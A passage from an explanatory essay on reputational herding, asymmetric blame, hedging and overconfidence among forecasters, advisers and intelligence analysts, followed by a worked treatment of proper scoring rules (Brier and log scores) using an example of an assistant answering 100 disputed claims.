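All of this differs from the behavior in the best-known theory of herding, though people often call it herding too. In that theory, from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers decide one after another whether to invest, and a manager may copy an earlier decision and ignore substantial evidence of her own to protect her reputation. Able managers tend to see similar signals, so if the second manager contradicts the first, observers conclude that both are probably less able. When the second manager copies the first, observers learn nothing about her evidence. This kind of herding also requires an earlier decision to copy, whereas Ottaviani and Sørensen's economist shades her forecast even if she is the only forecaster in the country.

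Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required the errors of able managers to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also called *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this was true only in a special case, where a manager's signal reveals nothing about her own ability. In the symmetrical version of the model, this case requires success and failure to be equally likely at the start. Even then, the first manager's decision shifts the odds, so the condition fails for the second manager, who may copy the first even when their signals are independent.

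Herding can also be innocent. Earlier decisions are evidence, and once enough of them agree, a sensible person will follow them even if her own evidence points the other way. If five institutions give the same answer to a disputed question, an outsider can't tell from their agreement alone whether they found each other's evidence persuasive or were afraid to differ.

A good reputation may also protect people who dissent. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which decision makers with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own signals more and a bad outcome harms them less. If that is right, an established developer could depart from the consensus with less risk than a new one.

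### What forecasters' records show

Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes do, so low variance is not by itself a sign of herding, though newspapers often treat it as one. In the example with both precisions at 1, the honest forecast has half the variance of growth. A better test is whether the error can be predicted from the forecast. Someone who exaggerates will tend to be too high when her forecast is high and too low when it is low, and someone who shades will show the opposite pattern.

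Marinovic and colleagues applied their model to 1,318 year-end forecasts of US economic growth that Business Week collected from 1972 to 2004. High forecasts did tend to be too high, with a correlation of 0.41 between forecast and error. The researchers estimated that an honest forecaster would have given her private signal a weight of 0.13, because the signals were very noisy. The actual weight was about twice that, at 0.27. Reputation seemed to matter so little that the researchers could not rule out that forecasters cared only about winning the contest.

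This is evidence that forecasters exaggerated, at least in that survey, but it is weaker evidence about their motives. The estimate compares the forecasts with only 33 yearly outcomes and treats the years as independent. It also assumes that all the forecasters started from the same beliefs. If they didn't, some of the apparent exaggeration would be honest disagreement. Forecasters who overrated their own evidence would also give it too much weight, even if they weren't trying to win a prize.

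The findings on security analysts, who forecast company earnings and recommend shares, are mixed. Marinovic and colleagues cite two papers from 2006, by Chen and Jiang and by Bernhardt and colleagues, which found that analysts gave their private information too much weight. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010) studied recommendations and found that the market reacted more strongly to those further from the consensus. That fits herding, because if analysts tend to stay close to the consensus, a recommendation that departs from it carries more information. Keane and Runkle had earlier questioned whether the biases in such data were statistically significant, because forecasters' errors are correlated and a thousand forecasts therefore contain less evidence than a thousand independent ones would.

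Differences between forecasters fit the reputational theory somewhat better. Several researchers found that less experienced analysts herd more, as one would expect of people still building a reputation. Lamont (2002) found that older, established forecasters made more extreme forecasts, and that these were less accurate. So the boldness that comes with a secure reputation does not necessarily make forecasts better.

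Anonymous surveys ought to help separate honest forecasts from strategic ones. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs one that identifies forecasters by code number instead of name. Marinovic and colleagues compared it with a survey that printed names, expecting less exaggeration in the anonymous forecasts. They found even more spread, which might mean more exaggeration. But people in the industry told them that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication, so the comparison may not show much about the effect of anonymity.

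### An experiment with balls inside balls

Records of real forecasts don't show what the forecaster privately believed. *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) avoided this problem through a laboratory experiment with 94 participants at Bocconi University in Milan. Each ball in the experiment had a coloured shell and a hidden core, and either could be blue or orange. The reporter saw the shell and forecast the colour of the core. Each ball was equally likely to come from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched, or an uninformative urn, where the shell gave no information about the core. Neither player knew which urn a ball had come from.

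Before seeing the shell, the reporter chose whether to report its colour truthfully or always say "blue". The evaluator then saw the report and the core and estimated the probability that the ball had come from the informative urn. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned. The pairs changed every round for 64 rounds. In half of the rounds, 6 of the 10 cores were blue, and in the other half, 8 were.

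Suppose the reporter draws an orange shell and the evaluator trusts her. If her report matches the core, the evaluator estimates a two in three chance that she is well informed. If it doesn't match, the estimate is 0. With 6 blue cores, an orange shell makes an orange core 67% likely, so her average estimate is higher if she tells the truth (0.44) than if she says "blue" (0.22). With 8 blue cores, the core is still 57% likely to be blue after an orange shell, so her average estimate is higher if she says "blue" (0.38) than if she tells the truth (0.29). The theory thus predicts more misreporting where one answer was already widely expected.

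Reporters did move in that direction. Once they had some experience, they chose the truthful plan 49% of the time with 6 blue cores and 37% of the time with 8. But about half of the choices with 6 blue cores were still for misreporting, even though the theory allows truthful reporting in that case. About 41% of reporters misreported most of the time in both conditions, and 30% were mostly truthful in both, perhaps because they disliked lying. Only 15% switched between truthful reporting and misreporting as the theory predicts.

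Evaluators punished wrong reports of "blue" too heavily, which happened to reduce what reporters gained by misreporting. Such reports were often deliberate misreports, especially with 8 blue cores, so they were weak evidence that the urn was uninformative. An evaluator who understood the reporters' behavior would have estimated a 44% chance of the informative urn after a wrong report with 8 blue cores, but the average estimate was 30%. Even so, reporters with 8 blue cores gained more by misreporting than by telling the truth.

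The researchers then replaced the evaluators with computers. When the computer always treated the report as truthful, the share of truthful plans rose to about 66% with 6 blue cores and stayed about the same with 8. When the computer started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and estimated it from experience, people behaved as they had with human evaluators. Early misreporting kept the computer's estimate of honesty low, which left people little reason to be truthful.

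The game was simpler than any real forecast, since a reporter could lie in only one direction and only about a colour. Meloso and colleagues still conclude that rewards should be tied to accuracy in ways that don't depend on whether the audience trusts the expert. The form of the answer also matters. With 8 blue cores, even a reporter paid only for naming the right colour would say "blue" after an orange shell, because blue is still the better guess. If she were instead paid for the accuracy of a stated probability of blue, she would say 57% after an orange shell and 92% after a blue one.

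## Testing whether confident errors are blamed more than vague answers

The claim that blame is asymmetric involves three quantities that an outsider can try to measure: the credit for a definite answer that proves right, the blame for one that proves wrong, and the penalty for a vague answer. Fear of blame explains an institution's hedging only if the blame for wrong answers is large and the other two are small. These conditions may not hold, because confident people often win clients and elections, and their audiences rarely go back to check what they said.

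### What happens to confident advisers who are wrong

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, asked 184 people, most of them students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. Participants spread their probabilities over fourteen ten-pound bands, then revised their guess after reading a tip from a fictional adviser who, they were told, had seen a full-body photograph. Some advisers put about 95% on a single band and others about 30%. For the first five photographs, each adviser was either always right or always wrong by two to four bands, and participants learned the true weight after each guess. At the end they rated the adviser on qualities such as competence and reliability.

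The researchers later repeated this with new participants, as one part of a second study. The average ratings (higher is better) were as follows.

| Adviser's record | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, always right | 4.00 | 3.67 | +0.33 |
| First study, always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 | −0.61 |
| Second study, always right | 4.41 | 4.27 | +0.14 |
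| Second study, always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 | −0.59 |

Confidence lowered the ratings of advisers who were wrong more than it raised the ratings of those who were right. If an adviser cared only about these ratings, the commitment threshold would be 0.61/(0.61 + 0.33), or about 65%, in the first study and about 81% in the second. The second figure is uncertain because the gain of 0.14 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

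This is decent evidence for lopsided blame, but some of the blame was deserved. A calibrated adviser who said 95% each time would be wrong five times in a row only about three times in ten million. The unconfident adviser who was always right was also miscalibrated, since someone with a 30% chance each time gets five in a row only about once in 400 attempts. Participants forgave this mistake much more readily, but it was also less extreme. We can't tell from this how they would have treated a calibrated adviser whose 90% claims failed one time in ten.

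The unconfident adviser also gave a specific answer. He named a weight band and gave it a 30% chance of being right, when a blind guess among the fourteen bands would be right about 7% of the time. An adviser who said only that weight is hard to judge from a photograph might have been rated worse than anyone in the table.

Ratings also differ from influence, which Sah and colleagues measured as how far participants moved their guesses toward the advice, where 1 means all the way. In the first study, participants moved 0.84 of the way toward advice from accurate advisers and 0.54 toward advice from inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no significant difference.

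### When nobody checks

About a third of the second study's 377 participants learned for free whether the adviser had been right. Another third never found out. In that group, confident advisers got better ratings than unconfident ones (3.54 against 3.20) and had far more influence (0.93 against 0.60), and accuracy made no difference to either. The rest could buy the information for one lottery ticket per photograph, and could earn at most two tickets on each photograph. Confident advisers were again more persuasive in this group (0.77 against 0.54).

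People who could buy feedback did so only 22% of the time. They were also less likely to check the advisers who most needed checking: 35% of those with a confident adviser bought feedback at least once, against 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confidence had no effect on how far the buyers followed the advice, while the others followed confident advisers about twice as far as unconfident ones. (The buyers chose to buy, so they may have been more careful people to begin with.)

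So whether an institution benefits from sounding confident seems to depend on whether the audience finds out who was right. This is a problem for the idea that institutions hedge because questions are disputed. If nobody establishes where COVID-19 came from, the audience is like the participants who got no feedback, and an institution that gave a confident answer might benefit from it. An institution that expects hostile journalists to check its answers has less reason to expect that benefit.

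Other researchers have found audiences even more forgiving of overconfidence. Van Zant's *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)* reviews studies in which people rewarded confident advisers and did not penalise overconfidence enough to discourage it. Radzevick and Moore, who ran one of these studies, concluded that customers who behave this way are "getting what they paid for". On this view, advisers often do best to exaggerate their confidence rather than hedge.

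Van Zant then tested how advisers respond when the audience does punish them. Across four experiments, advisers expressed more overconfidence than people making the same kind of judgment in private, and they continued to do so after recipients had punished them for it. They inflated their confidence most when they knew others would assess their competence and when looking competent served their interests. This weakens the link between blame and hedging, because even people punished severely for confident errors may not become more cautious, at least while they are trying to impress someone.

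### Distrusting advice that changes and advice that doesn't

*Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't* (Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa, 2026) tested how people react when an adviser repeats a definite answer or withdraws it, using 262 participants and a virtual pot of coloured balls. A blue pot held three blue balls and two red ones, and a red pot held three red and two blue. In each of ten or twenty rounds, the adviser drew three balls, returning each one to the pot, and told a guesser "blue" or "red". The pot never changed, so an honest adviser's evidence improved over time. But in most versions there was a 20% or 50% chance that the adviser was paid to push one colour regardless of the truth.

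A guesser with no other information should always follow the advice, because even a possibly biased hint is better than nothing. In practice, people followed it about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow it when the adviser had just switched to recommending a different colour, and the longer the adviser had recommended the same one. When bias was impossible, repetition no longer made people less likely to follow the advice, but reversals still did. This suggests that people took repetition as a sign of bias and reversal as a sign of ignorance.

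People followed computer advisers about 6 percentage points more often, though with a standard error of 3.5 points this could be chance. When participants knew the computer was unbiased, neither reversals nor repetition significantly discouraged them from following it. When it might be biased, they still resisted reversals. Each computer condition had only about twenty people, and the researchers had told them exactly how the computer chose its hints, which is more than most users know about an AI assistant.

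Kamijo and colleagues did not let advisers say "I can't tell yet", so their experiment doesn't compare definite answers with vague ones. It does suggest a disadvantage of being definite that the simple formula for the commitment threshold omits. An adviser who says "blue" in round one, based on three balls, may later have to choose between looking stubborn and looking foolish. An adviser who said nothing until round five would have less to take back.

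### Intelligence agencies and the swing of blame

Decades of public criticism of spy agencies ought to provide better evidence than students guessing weights. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe "accountability ping-pong", in which critics punish whichever error happened last. Critics said after the attacks of September 2001 that the American agencies had failed to connect the dots, then said they had connected too many after the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction.

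Signal detection theory separates how well someone can tell two situations apart from how readily they raise an alarm. Suppose an agency issues a warning whenever a country's instability score passes some cut-off. Stable countries average 0 and unstable ones average 1, and scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the cut-off at 1, the agency catches 50% of the unstable countries and raises false alarms for about 16% of the stable ones. After a scandal over a missed coup, it might lower the cut-off to 0. It would then catch 84% of the unstable countries but raise false alarms for half of the stable ones, and the next scandal would be about those false alarms. The agency would be no better at telling the countries apart than before.

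After September 2001, critics blamed agencies for not giving a clear enough warning, which doesn't fit a simple account in which confident errors are blamed more than vague answers. Tetlock and Mellers nevertheless expect swings in criticism to produce vagueness, because any clear statement may offend the next set of critics. They invented a forecast about North Korea that they consider typical. In it, the regime will "quite likely" keep making threats, but the change of leader raises the possibility of sharp shifts toward either confrontation or conciliation. Its author could claim to have been right if nothing changed, if war broke out or if the country began economic reforms.

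They also offer a reason to expect that an agency is more likely to be blamed for a wrong answer than praised for careful reasoning. People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. However, this reason comes from general psychology, not from a count of what agencies' critics have said.

### The case that vagueness attracts blame

Friedman (2019) comes closer to such a tally in *War and Chance*. He reviewed episodes that people regard as intelligence failures, ran an experiment, and concluded that the usual view of blame may be "exactly backward". He argues that analysts who leave a judgment vague let critics make it sound worse than it was.

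A vague forecast can be blamed as if it were a confident error, as happened after the Bay of Pigs. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the report later said that the chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten and that he had meant the phrase as a warning. The head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked. Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it, and after the invasion collapsed he complained that they "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". A written "30%" would have been much harder to remember as an endorsement.

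Heard (2019), a CIA analyst who reviewed the book under a pen name, summarises the historical finding that critics have blamed specific judgments about as often as a lack of serious engagement with uncertainty. He is not fully persuaded. He notes that policymakers remember their own history in a flattering light, so a president's complaint about his advisers is poor evidence of what the advisers did wrong.

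Even if critics attacked as many vague judgments as definite ones, the two kinds could carry very different risks. Tetlock and Mellers say that the vast majority of intelligence estimates use vague language about likelihood. As an invented example, suppose an agency issues 900 vague judgments and 100 definite ones, and critics attack ten of each. A definite judgment is then nine times as likely to be attacked. To know whether an analyst is safer being vague, we need to count the judgments that critics left alone as well as those they attacked.

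Friedman accepts that analysts often receive unjust criticism, but argues that this need not distort their incentives to be clear. His conversations with hundreds of practitioners also make him doubt that many analysts avoid probabilities out of self-interest, and he thinks this behaviour is concentrated among senior officials and pundits. Tetlock and Mellers, however, find it hard to see the resistance to numbers as anything but obfuscation.

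Clear probabilities might also mislead the people who read them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this in survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information, which weakens the argument that vagueness prevents recklessness. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the less accurate, so institutions could still defend vagueness on grounds other than avoiding blame. The experiments did not test whom people blame afterwards.

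Friedman's book gives a reason for caution about studying blame by asking people about it. Officials in these experiments often insisted that small differences in probability would not affect their decisions, but their answers showed that the differences did. Audiences may be equally unreliable when they describe what they reward.

### Overconfident officials in underconfident agencies

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman found that national security officials were overconfident. We might expect the opposite if blame pushed everyone in the field toward caution. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty countries, asking them to estimate the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When the officials said 90%, the statements were true 57%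 of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering "50%" to everything. Over two thirds of the officials scored worse than 0.250.

The statements the officials considered likely were true more often than the ones they considered unlikely, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit of this knowledge. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every answer. Brief training helped, as officials who spent about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence averaged 0.274, better than the 0.291 averaged by those who didn't.

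The Canadian intelligence unit's forecasts were slightly underconfident, according to Mandel and Barnes, but they all came from one division, which covered the Middle East. Friedman mentions two other studies that point in different directions. Nicholas Miller examined 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation from American National Intelligence Estimates and found them very overconfident at first, but better over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner looked at 99 forecasts by American analysts and found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others. So agencies aren't always underconfident, but underconfidence can arise even in an agency full of overconfident people, for several reasons.

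The officials in Friedman's study gave quick answers on a wide range of subjects, and he describes the results as a measure of intuition. The Canadian analysts, by contrast, wrote about their own region for their job. Someone who is rash about world defence spending may still be careful about a country she has studied for ten years.

Combining opinions can also make a group underconfident when none of its members is, even if nobody fears blame. If three analysts start from even odds and each finds an independent piece of evidence that alone justifies 70%, the evidence together justifies about 93%. But if they average their views, they will publish 70%.

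Blame may explain part of the difference between the officials and the Canadian analysts. The officials took the survey as part of a course and got private feedback, so a wrong answer had few consequences for them. An analyst who signs a published forecast has more to lose and may state less confidence than they have. But this shading can't explain the whole difference. In the earlier model, with the strength of blame set at 3, a speaker who believes 90% reports 75%, which is still far too high for statements that prove true 57% of the time. The Canadian analysts must also have judged better, whether or not they shaded their forecasts.

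An agency could separate these explanations by recording each analyst's own probability before anyone else reads the draft, then comparing it with the published one. If the private numbers are already too cautious, the cause lies with the analysts or their training. If only the published numbers are too cautious, the cause is probably the reviewers, the averaging or the fear of blame. Asking reviewers to write down why they changed a figure would help.

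### What a file of failures can't show

Much of what we know about blame comes from inquiries into failures, and looking only at failures makes good forecasters look bad. In the 100-claim example, a critic who collects the calibrated assistant's mistakes will find about 25 false claims, 20 that it called 60% likely and 5 that it called 90% likely. A rival that said "50%" every time will look better on every one of them, because 50% is closer to the truth than 60% or 90% when a claim is false. The critic's collection leaves out the 75 true claims, on which the calibrated assistant is always closer.

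Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. The bias depends on which outcomes attract attention. If people look back only after disasters, the forecaster who always predicts disaster seems the wisest, so forecasters face pressure to be alarmist rather than vague. In both cases, the mistake is choosing which forecasts to review based on how events turned out.

Tetlock and Mellers add that a single failure proves an analyst wrong only if she gave a probability of 0% or 100%. People find this hard to accept because, once they know the outcome, they tend to exaggerate how predictable it was.

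The remedy is to review together all the claims that got the same probability. Among the 50 claims given 90%, 7 or 8 false ones would be unremarkable. If the claims are independent, a calibrated assistant would get 10 or more wrong only about one time in 40, so that many errors would give a reviewer good reason to suspect overconfidence. It would get none wrong only about one time in 200, so a perfect record would suggest that the assistant is understating its confidence.

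### Auditing an institution's own record of blame

None of these studies can tell a particular institution how lopsided its own blame is, but it can find out from its records. Few seem to have tried anything of the kind. According to Friedman, the American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data even on accuracy, on the grounds that it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. An audit of blame might go like this:

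1. Draw a random sample from all the answers that the institution gave in some past period, and not from its file of complaints.
2. Ask people who don't know the outcomes to mark each answer as definite or vague, and to judge how strong the evidence was at the time.
3. Ask a separate group to establish which of the definite answers were right, leaving out any that nobody can settle.
4. Record what happened to the speaker after each answer, including nothing: praise, promotion, complaints, hostile articles, reprimands.
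5. Work out the average consequence for each type of answer, and from those averages the commitment threshold.

Here is an invented result for 400 answers, counting each case of praise as one point and each case of criticism as minus one.

| Type of answer | Number | Praised | Criticised | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite and right | 120 | 12 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Definite and wrong | 30 | 0 | 18 | −0.6 |
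| Vague | 250 | 0 | 25 | −0.1 |

Critics attacked 18 of the 30 wrong answers (60%) but only 10% of the vague ones. Because there were more vague answers, they still drew more attacks in total, 25, so complaint counts alone could make vagueness look more dangerous than error. With credit C = 0.1, blame B = 0.6 and a penalty for vagueness d = 0.1, the threshold (B − d)/(B + C) is 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. With only 30 wrong answers, sampling error in the 60% figure alone could put the threshold anywhere from about 62% to 77%.

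The weights matter more than the sampling error. If a typical attack on a wrong answer does three times as much damage as a complaint about a vague one, B rises to 1.8 and the threshold to 89%. The auditors should therefore set the weights before they see the results, perhaps by asking staff how many mild complaints they would accept to avoid one hostile front-page story. They should also repeat the calculation using only questions with strong evidence. Vague answers may attract little criticism because many of them concern questions that nobody could have answered more precisely, and a vague answer to an easy question may bring the speaker much more blame than the overall average suggests.

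Staff respond to the blame they expect, which may differ from the blame the institution's critics actually assign. Before anyone publishes the table, it is worth asking the staff who write the answers to guess its figures. If they think critics attack 90% of wrong answers when the true figure is 60%, they will behave as though the threshold were 80% instead of 71%. Showing them the real figures might then reduce some of the hedging, even if the critics don't change.

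## Choosing a scoring rule: what the Brier and log scores do to a uniform hedge

An institution that is blamed more for some errors than for others could try to change its critics' minds, or it could judge its speakers by a fixed rule that turns each stated probability and its outcome into a number. Weather forecasters have long looked for such a rule. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, complained that the usual ways of grading forecasts led to "hedging" or "playing the system". Forecasters often found it easier to work out which forecast would earn a good grade than to predict the weather. Brier proposed a score that he thought would remove this temptation, provided that forecasters stated probabilities.

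### Why honesty earns the best score

Let q be the probability that a speaker states for a claim. The Brier score is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. The log score is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. Lower is better for both. An answer of 90% scores 0.01 on the Brier score and 0.105 on the log score if the claim is true, and 0.81 and 2.303 if it is false. (Brier's own formula adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.)

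Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, credit the log score to the statistician I. J. Good. In his 1952 paper, reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), Good suggested a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately and noted a connection with information theory.

Suppose that the speaker's credence is p. Her expected Brier score is

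p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

She can't change p(1 − p) by what she says, and (q − p)² is zero only if she reports q = p. Her expected log score is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope as q changes is (q − p)/[q(1 − q)]. This is negative while q is below p and positive once q is above it, so the expected score improves until she reaches her credence and gets worse after that.

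The Brier and log scores are therefore strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses this term for a rule under which every report other than the speaker's true belief scores worse on average.

Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the institution used the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring it. The expected gap is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, or p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so a report of 0% or 100% always minimizes it. A speaker with a credence of 60% expects a gap of 0.48 if she says "60%" and 0.40 if she says "100%". On the 100 disputed claims, an assistant that reported 90% and 60% honestly would average 0.33, and one that declared all of them certain would average 0.25. An institution that used this score to reduce hedging would get false certainty.

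The proofs don't require the speaker's credences to be accurate. But as Buchweitz and colleagues point out, a forecaster's own forecast is formally guaranteed to be her best option only if she knows the true probabilities. If an assistant's 90% claims are true 70% of the time, it would score better by saying "70%". This gives it a reason to correct its credences, which the institution should welcome.

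### Scoring the 100 claims

Here is how five ways of answering the 100 claims would score if 45 of the 50 strong claims and 30 of the 50 weak ones were true. Shading marks the answers that the earlier model of blame predicts at λ = 3.

| Answers | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: 90% on strong claims, 60% on weak ones | 0.1650 | 0.499 |
| Shaded: 75% on strong claims, 50% on weak ones | 0.1813 | 0.545 |
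| 75% on every claim | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| 99% on every claim | 0.2451 | 1.159 |
| 50% on every claim | 0.2500 | 0.693 |

The assistant that says "50%" every time never makes an error a critic could quote, but it has the worst Brier score in the table. It gets 0.25 on each claim, whether the claim is true or false.

On the Brier score, the assistant that always says "99%" does only slightly better than the hedger. If 74 of the claims were true instead of 75, it would score 0.2549 and fall behind. On the log score it is already far behind, because each of its 25 errors carries a penalty of 4.6 points. It would need about 85 true claims out of 100 to catch up.

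So an institution that worries about overconfidence as well as hedging has a reason to prefer the log score. But if a speaker calls a false claim certain, the log score for that claim is infinite, and so is the average over any set of claims that includes it. Institutions usually prevent this by limiting reports to a range such as 1% to 99%, which caps the penalty for a single error at 4.6. An assistant that is 99.9% confident then has to report 99%, but this worsens its expected score very little.

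Brier illustrated his score with ten actual forecasts of rain, which averaged 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who had said "30%" each time would have scored 0.42, the best possible result for a constant answer, but he could have known the right constant only afterwards. If a forecaster said only 0% or 100% without the skill to justify it, Brier thought a little experience with the score would show him he was "fooling nobody but himself". Some of the Bureau's forecasters criticised the method at first, which Brier attributed partly to misunderstanding and partly to their disappointment at finding how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence.

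### What a calibration test misses

A constant answer of "75%" is calibrated on the 100 claims but doesn't discriminate between them. A formula that Murphy published in 1973 measures the two properties separately. As set out by Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, it is

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

To calculate the terms, we group the answers by stated probability. Reliability is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its claims that proved true, averaged over all the claims. Confusingly, a high reliability figure means poor calibration. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share of true claims and the overall share, averaged in the same way. Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims times the share of false ones, which here is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for every speaker.

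| Answers | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: 90% and 60% | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Shaded: 75% and 50% | 0.0163 | 0.0225 |
| 75% on every claim | 0 | 0 |
| 99% on every claim | 0.0576 | 0 |
| 50% on every claim | 0.0625 | 0 |

An auditor who tested only calibration would pass the assistant that always says "75%" and fail the one that shades its answers. But the shaded answers separate strong claims from weak ones as well as the honest answers do, while the constant answer doesn't separate them at all.

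An auditor might reverse half of the claims at random, so that "the virus came from a laboratory" becomes "the virus did not come from a laboratory". About half of the claims would then be true, and the assistant that always says "50%" would be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would still be 0.25, and the honest assistant's 0.165. Reversing claims is still useful because it exposes a program that agrees with whatever it reads. Such a program would score 0.49 if it said "99%" to everything.

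Brier gave an example of the opposite fault, useful forecasts with poor calibration. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but it fell only about half the time when the forecaster had said 80% or more. Brier advised that the forecaster adjust his scale. He also warned that good agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies does not by itself show that forecasts are useful.

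Siegert explains the formula by replacing each stated probability with the share of claims in its group that proved true, then scoring the answers again. The reliability term is the resulting improvement in score. The resolution term is the gap between this corrected score and the score for always stating the overall share of true claims. The method needs only a score and a way of correcting the answers, so it also works for the log score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), by Bröcker, shows that any proper score can be split up this way.

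The log score's penalty for miscalibration is 0.597 for the "99%" assistant and 0.131 for the "50%" assistant. The Brier score's penalties for miscalibration are nearly equal for the two assistants, which is why the two scores rank blanket confidence so differently.

The formula can mislead if the groups are small. If an assistant gives 100 claims 100 different probabilities, each group contains one claim, so its share of true claims is either 0 or 1, and even an honest assistant looks badly calibrated. Auditors usually group nearby probabilities, such as those from 85% to 95%, though the three terms may then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

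### Confident errors still cost the most

Proper scores penalize confident errors heavily. The following table compares other answers with the safe answer of 50%.

| Stated probability | Brier: gain if true | Brier: loss if false | Log: gain if true | Log: loss if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 3.91 |

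Compared with a 50% hedge, a wrong answer given at 99% confidence loses nearly three times as many points as a right one gains on the Brier score, and nearly six times as many on the log score. A critic who blames confident errors more than cautious ones is therefore doing roughly what a proper score does, except that the critic gives little or no credit for confident answers that prove right.

Compared with the hedger, the calibrated assistant gains 45 × 0.24 = 10.8 Brier points on the strong claims it gets right and loses 5 × 0.56 = 2.8 on those it gets wrong, a net gain of 8. If it got no credit for being right, only the loss of 2.8 would remain, and it would have done better to say "50%". On the weak claims it gains 2.7 and loses 2.2, a net gain of 0.5, so nearly all of the reward for not hedging comes from questions with strong evidence.

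Proper scores also vary the ratio of loss to gain with the probability stated. If a wrong answer always loses 19 times what a right one gains, a speaker whose credence is 90% expects a net loss from any definite answer. Under the Brier score, "99%" has a better expected score than "50%" only if her credence is above 74.5%, but "60%" does better than "50%" if her credence is above 55%. Unless her credence is exactly 50%, stating it gives her a better expected score than the hedge.

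### Matching the score to the users

There are infinitely many proper scores. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy gave a general description of them for finite sets of outcomes in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery's version of the result shows how to construct a score from a curve giving an honest speaker's expected penalty at each credence p. If the curve bends downward everywhere, as p(1 − p) does, the score is strictly proper.

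One way to choose a scoring rule is to consider the people who will act on the answers. Suppose a user acts on a claim when its stated probability is above her threshold c. The speaker receives a penalty of c whenever this user acts on a false claim and 1 − c whenever she fails to act on a true one. This penalty is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one, because all reports on the same side of c receive the same penalty. Adding up the penalties for users with many different thresholds makes small differences in the stated probability affect the score.

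If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total is half the Brier score. If they cluster near 0 and 1, with density proportional to 1/[c(1 − c)], the total is the log score. (This way of building scores comes from a 1989 paper by Schervish, whose result Gneiting and Raftery review.) The log score gives a user with a threshold of 99% about 25 times the weight of a user with a threshold of 50%, whereas the Brier score gives them equal weight. The log score is probably the right choice for an assistant that answers questions about wild mushrooms. The Brier score is the more natural choice for questions where few users need near-certainty, and a single freak error changes its average less.

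The choice of score also affects which errors are penalised more. If the right answer is 90%, saying "80%" adds 0.010 to the expected Brier score and saying "99%" adds 0.008, so exaggeration is penalised slightly less. The log score penalises exaggeration far more, adding 0.037 for "80%" and 0.144 for "99%". Buchweitz and colleagues found similar differences among scores for forecasts of quantities, which assign probabilities to a range of values. For bell-curve forecasts, the log score penalises half the correct spread more than twice the correct spread. The continuous ranked probability score, another common proper score, does the reverse. When the researchers ranked forecasters of COVID-19 deaths by both scores, those with relatively flat forecasts generally ranked at least as high on the log score as on the continuous ranked probability score.

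### How many settled claims it takes

A good score on three questions may be luck. To compare the calibrated assistant with the 50% hedger, take the difference between their Brier scores on each claim. The average difference is 0.085 in the calibrated assistant's favour, but it varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of about 0.198. The standard error of the average over n claims is 0.198/√n, so the expected lead equals two standard errors when

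n = (2 × 0.198/0.085)² ≈ 22.

An institution could collect 22 settled claims in an afternoon, but the calculation behind that number is optimistic. With 22 claims, the calibrated assistant has only about an even chance of leading by at least two standard errors. The auditor needs 49 claims to raise that chance to about five in six. The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent. If they come in groups of five that are either all true or all false, as claims about a single laboratory accident might, the auditor needs 22 groups, or 110 claims, to match 22 independent claims.

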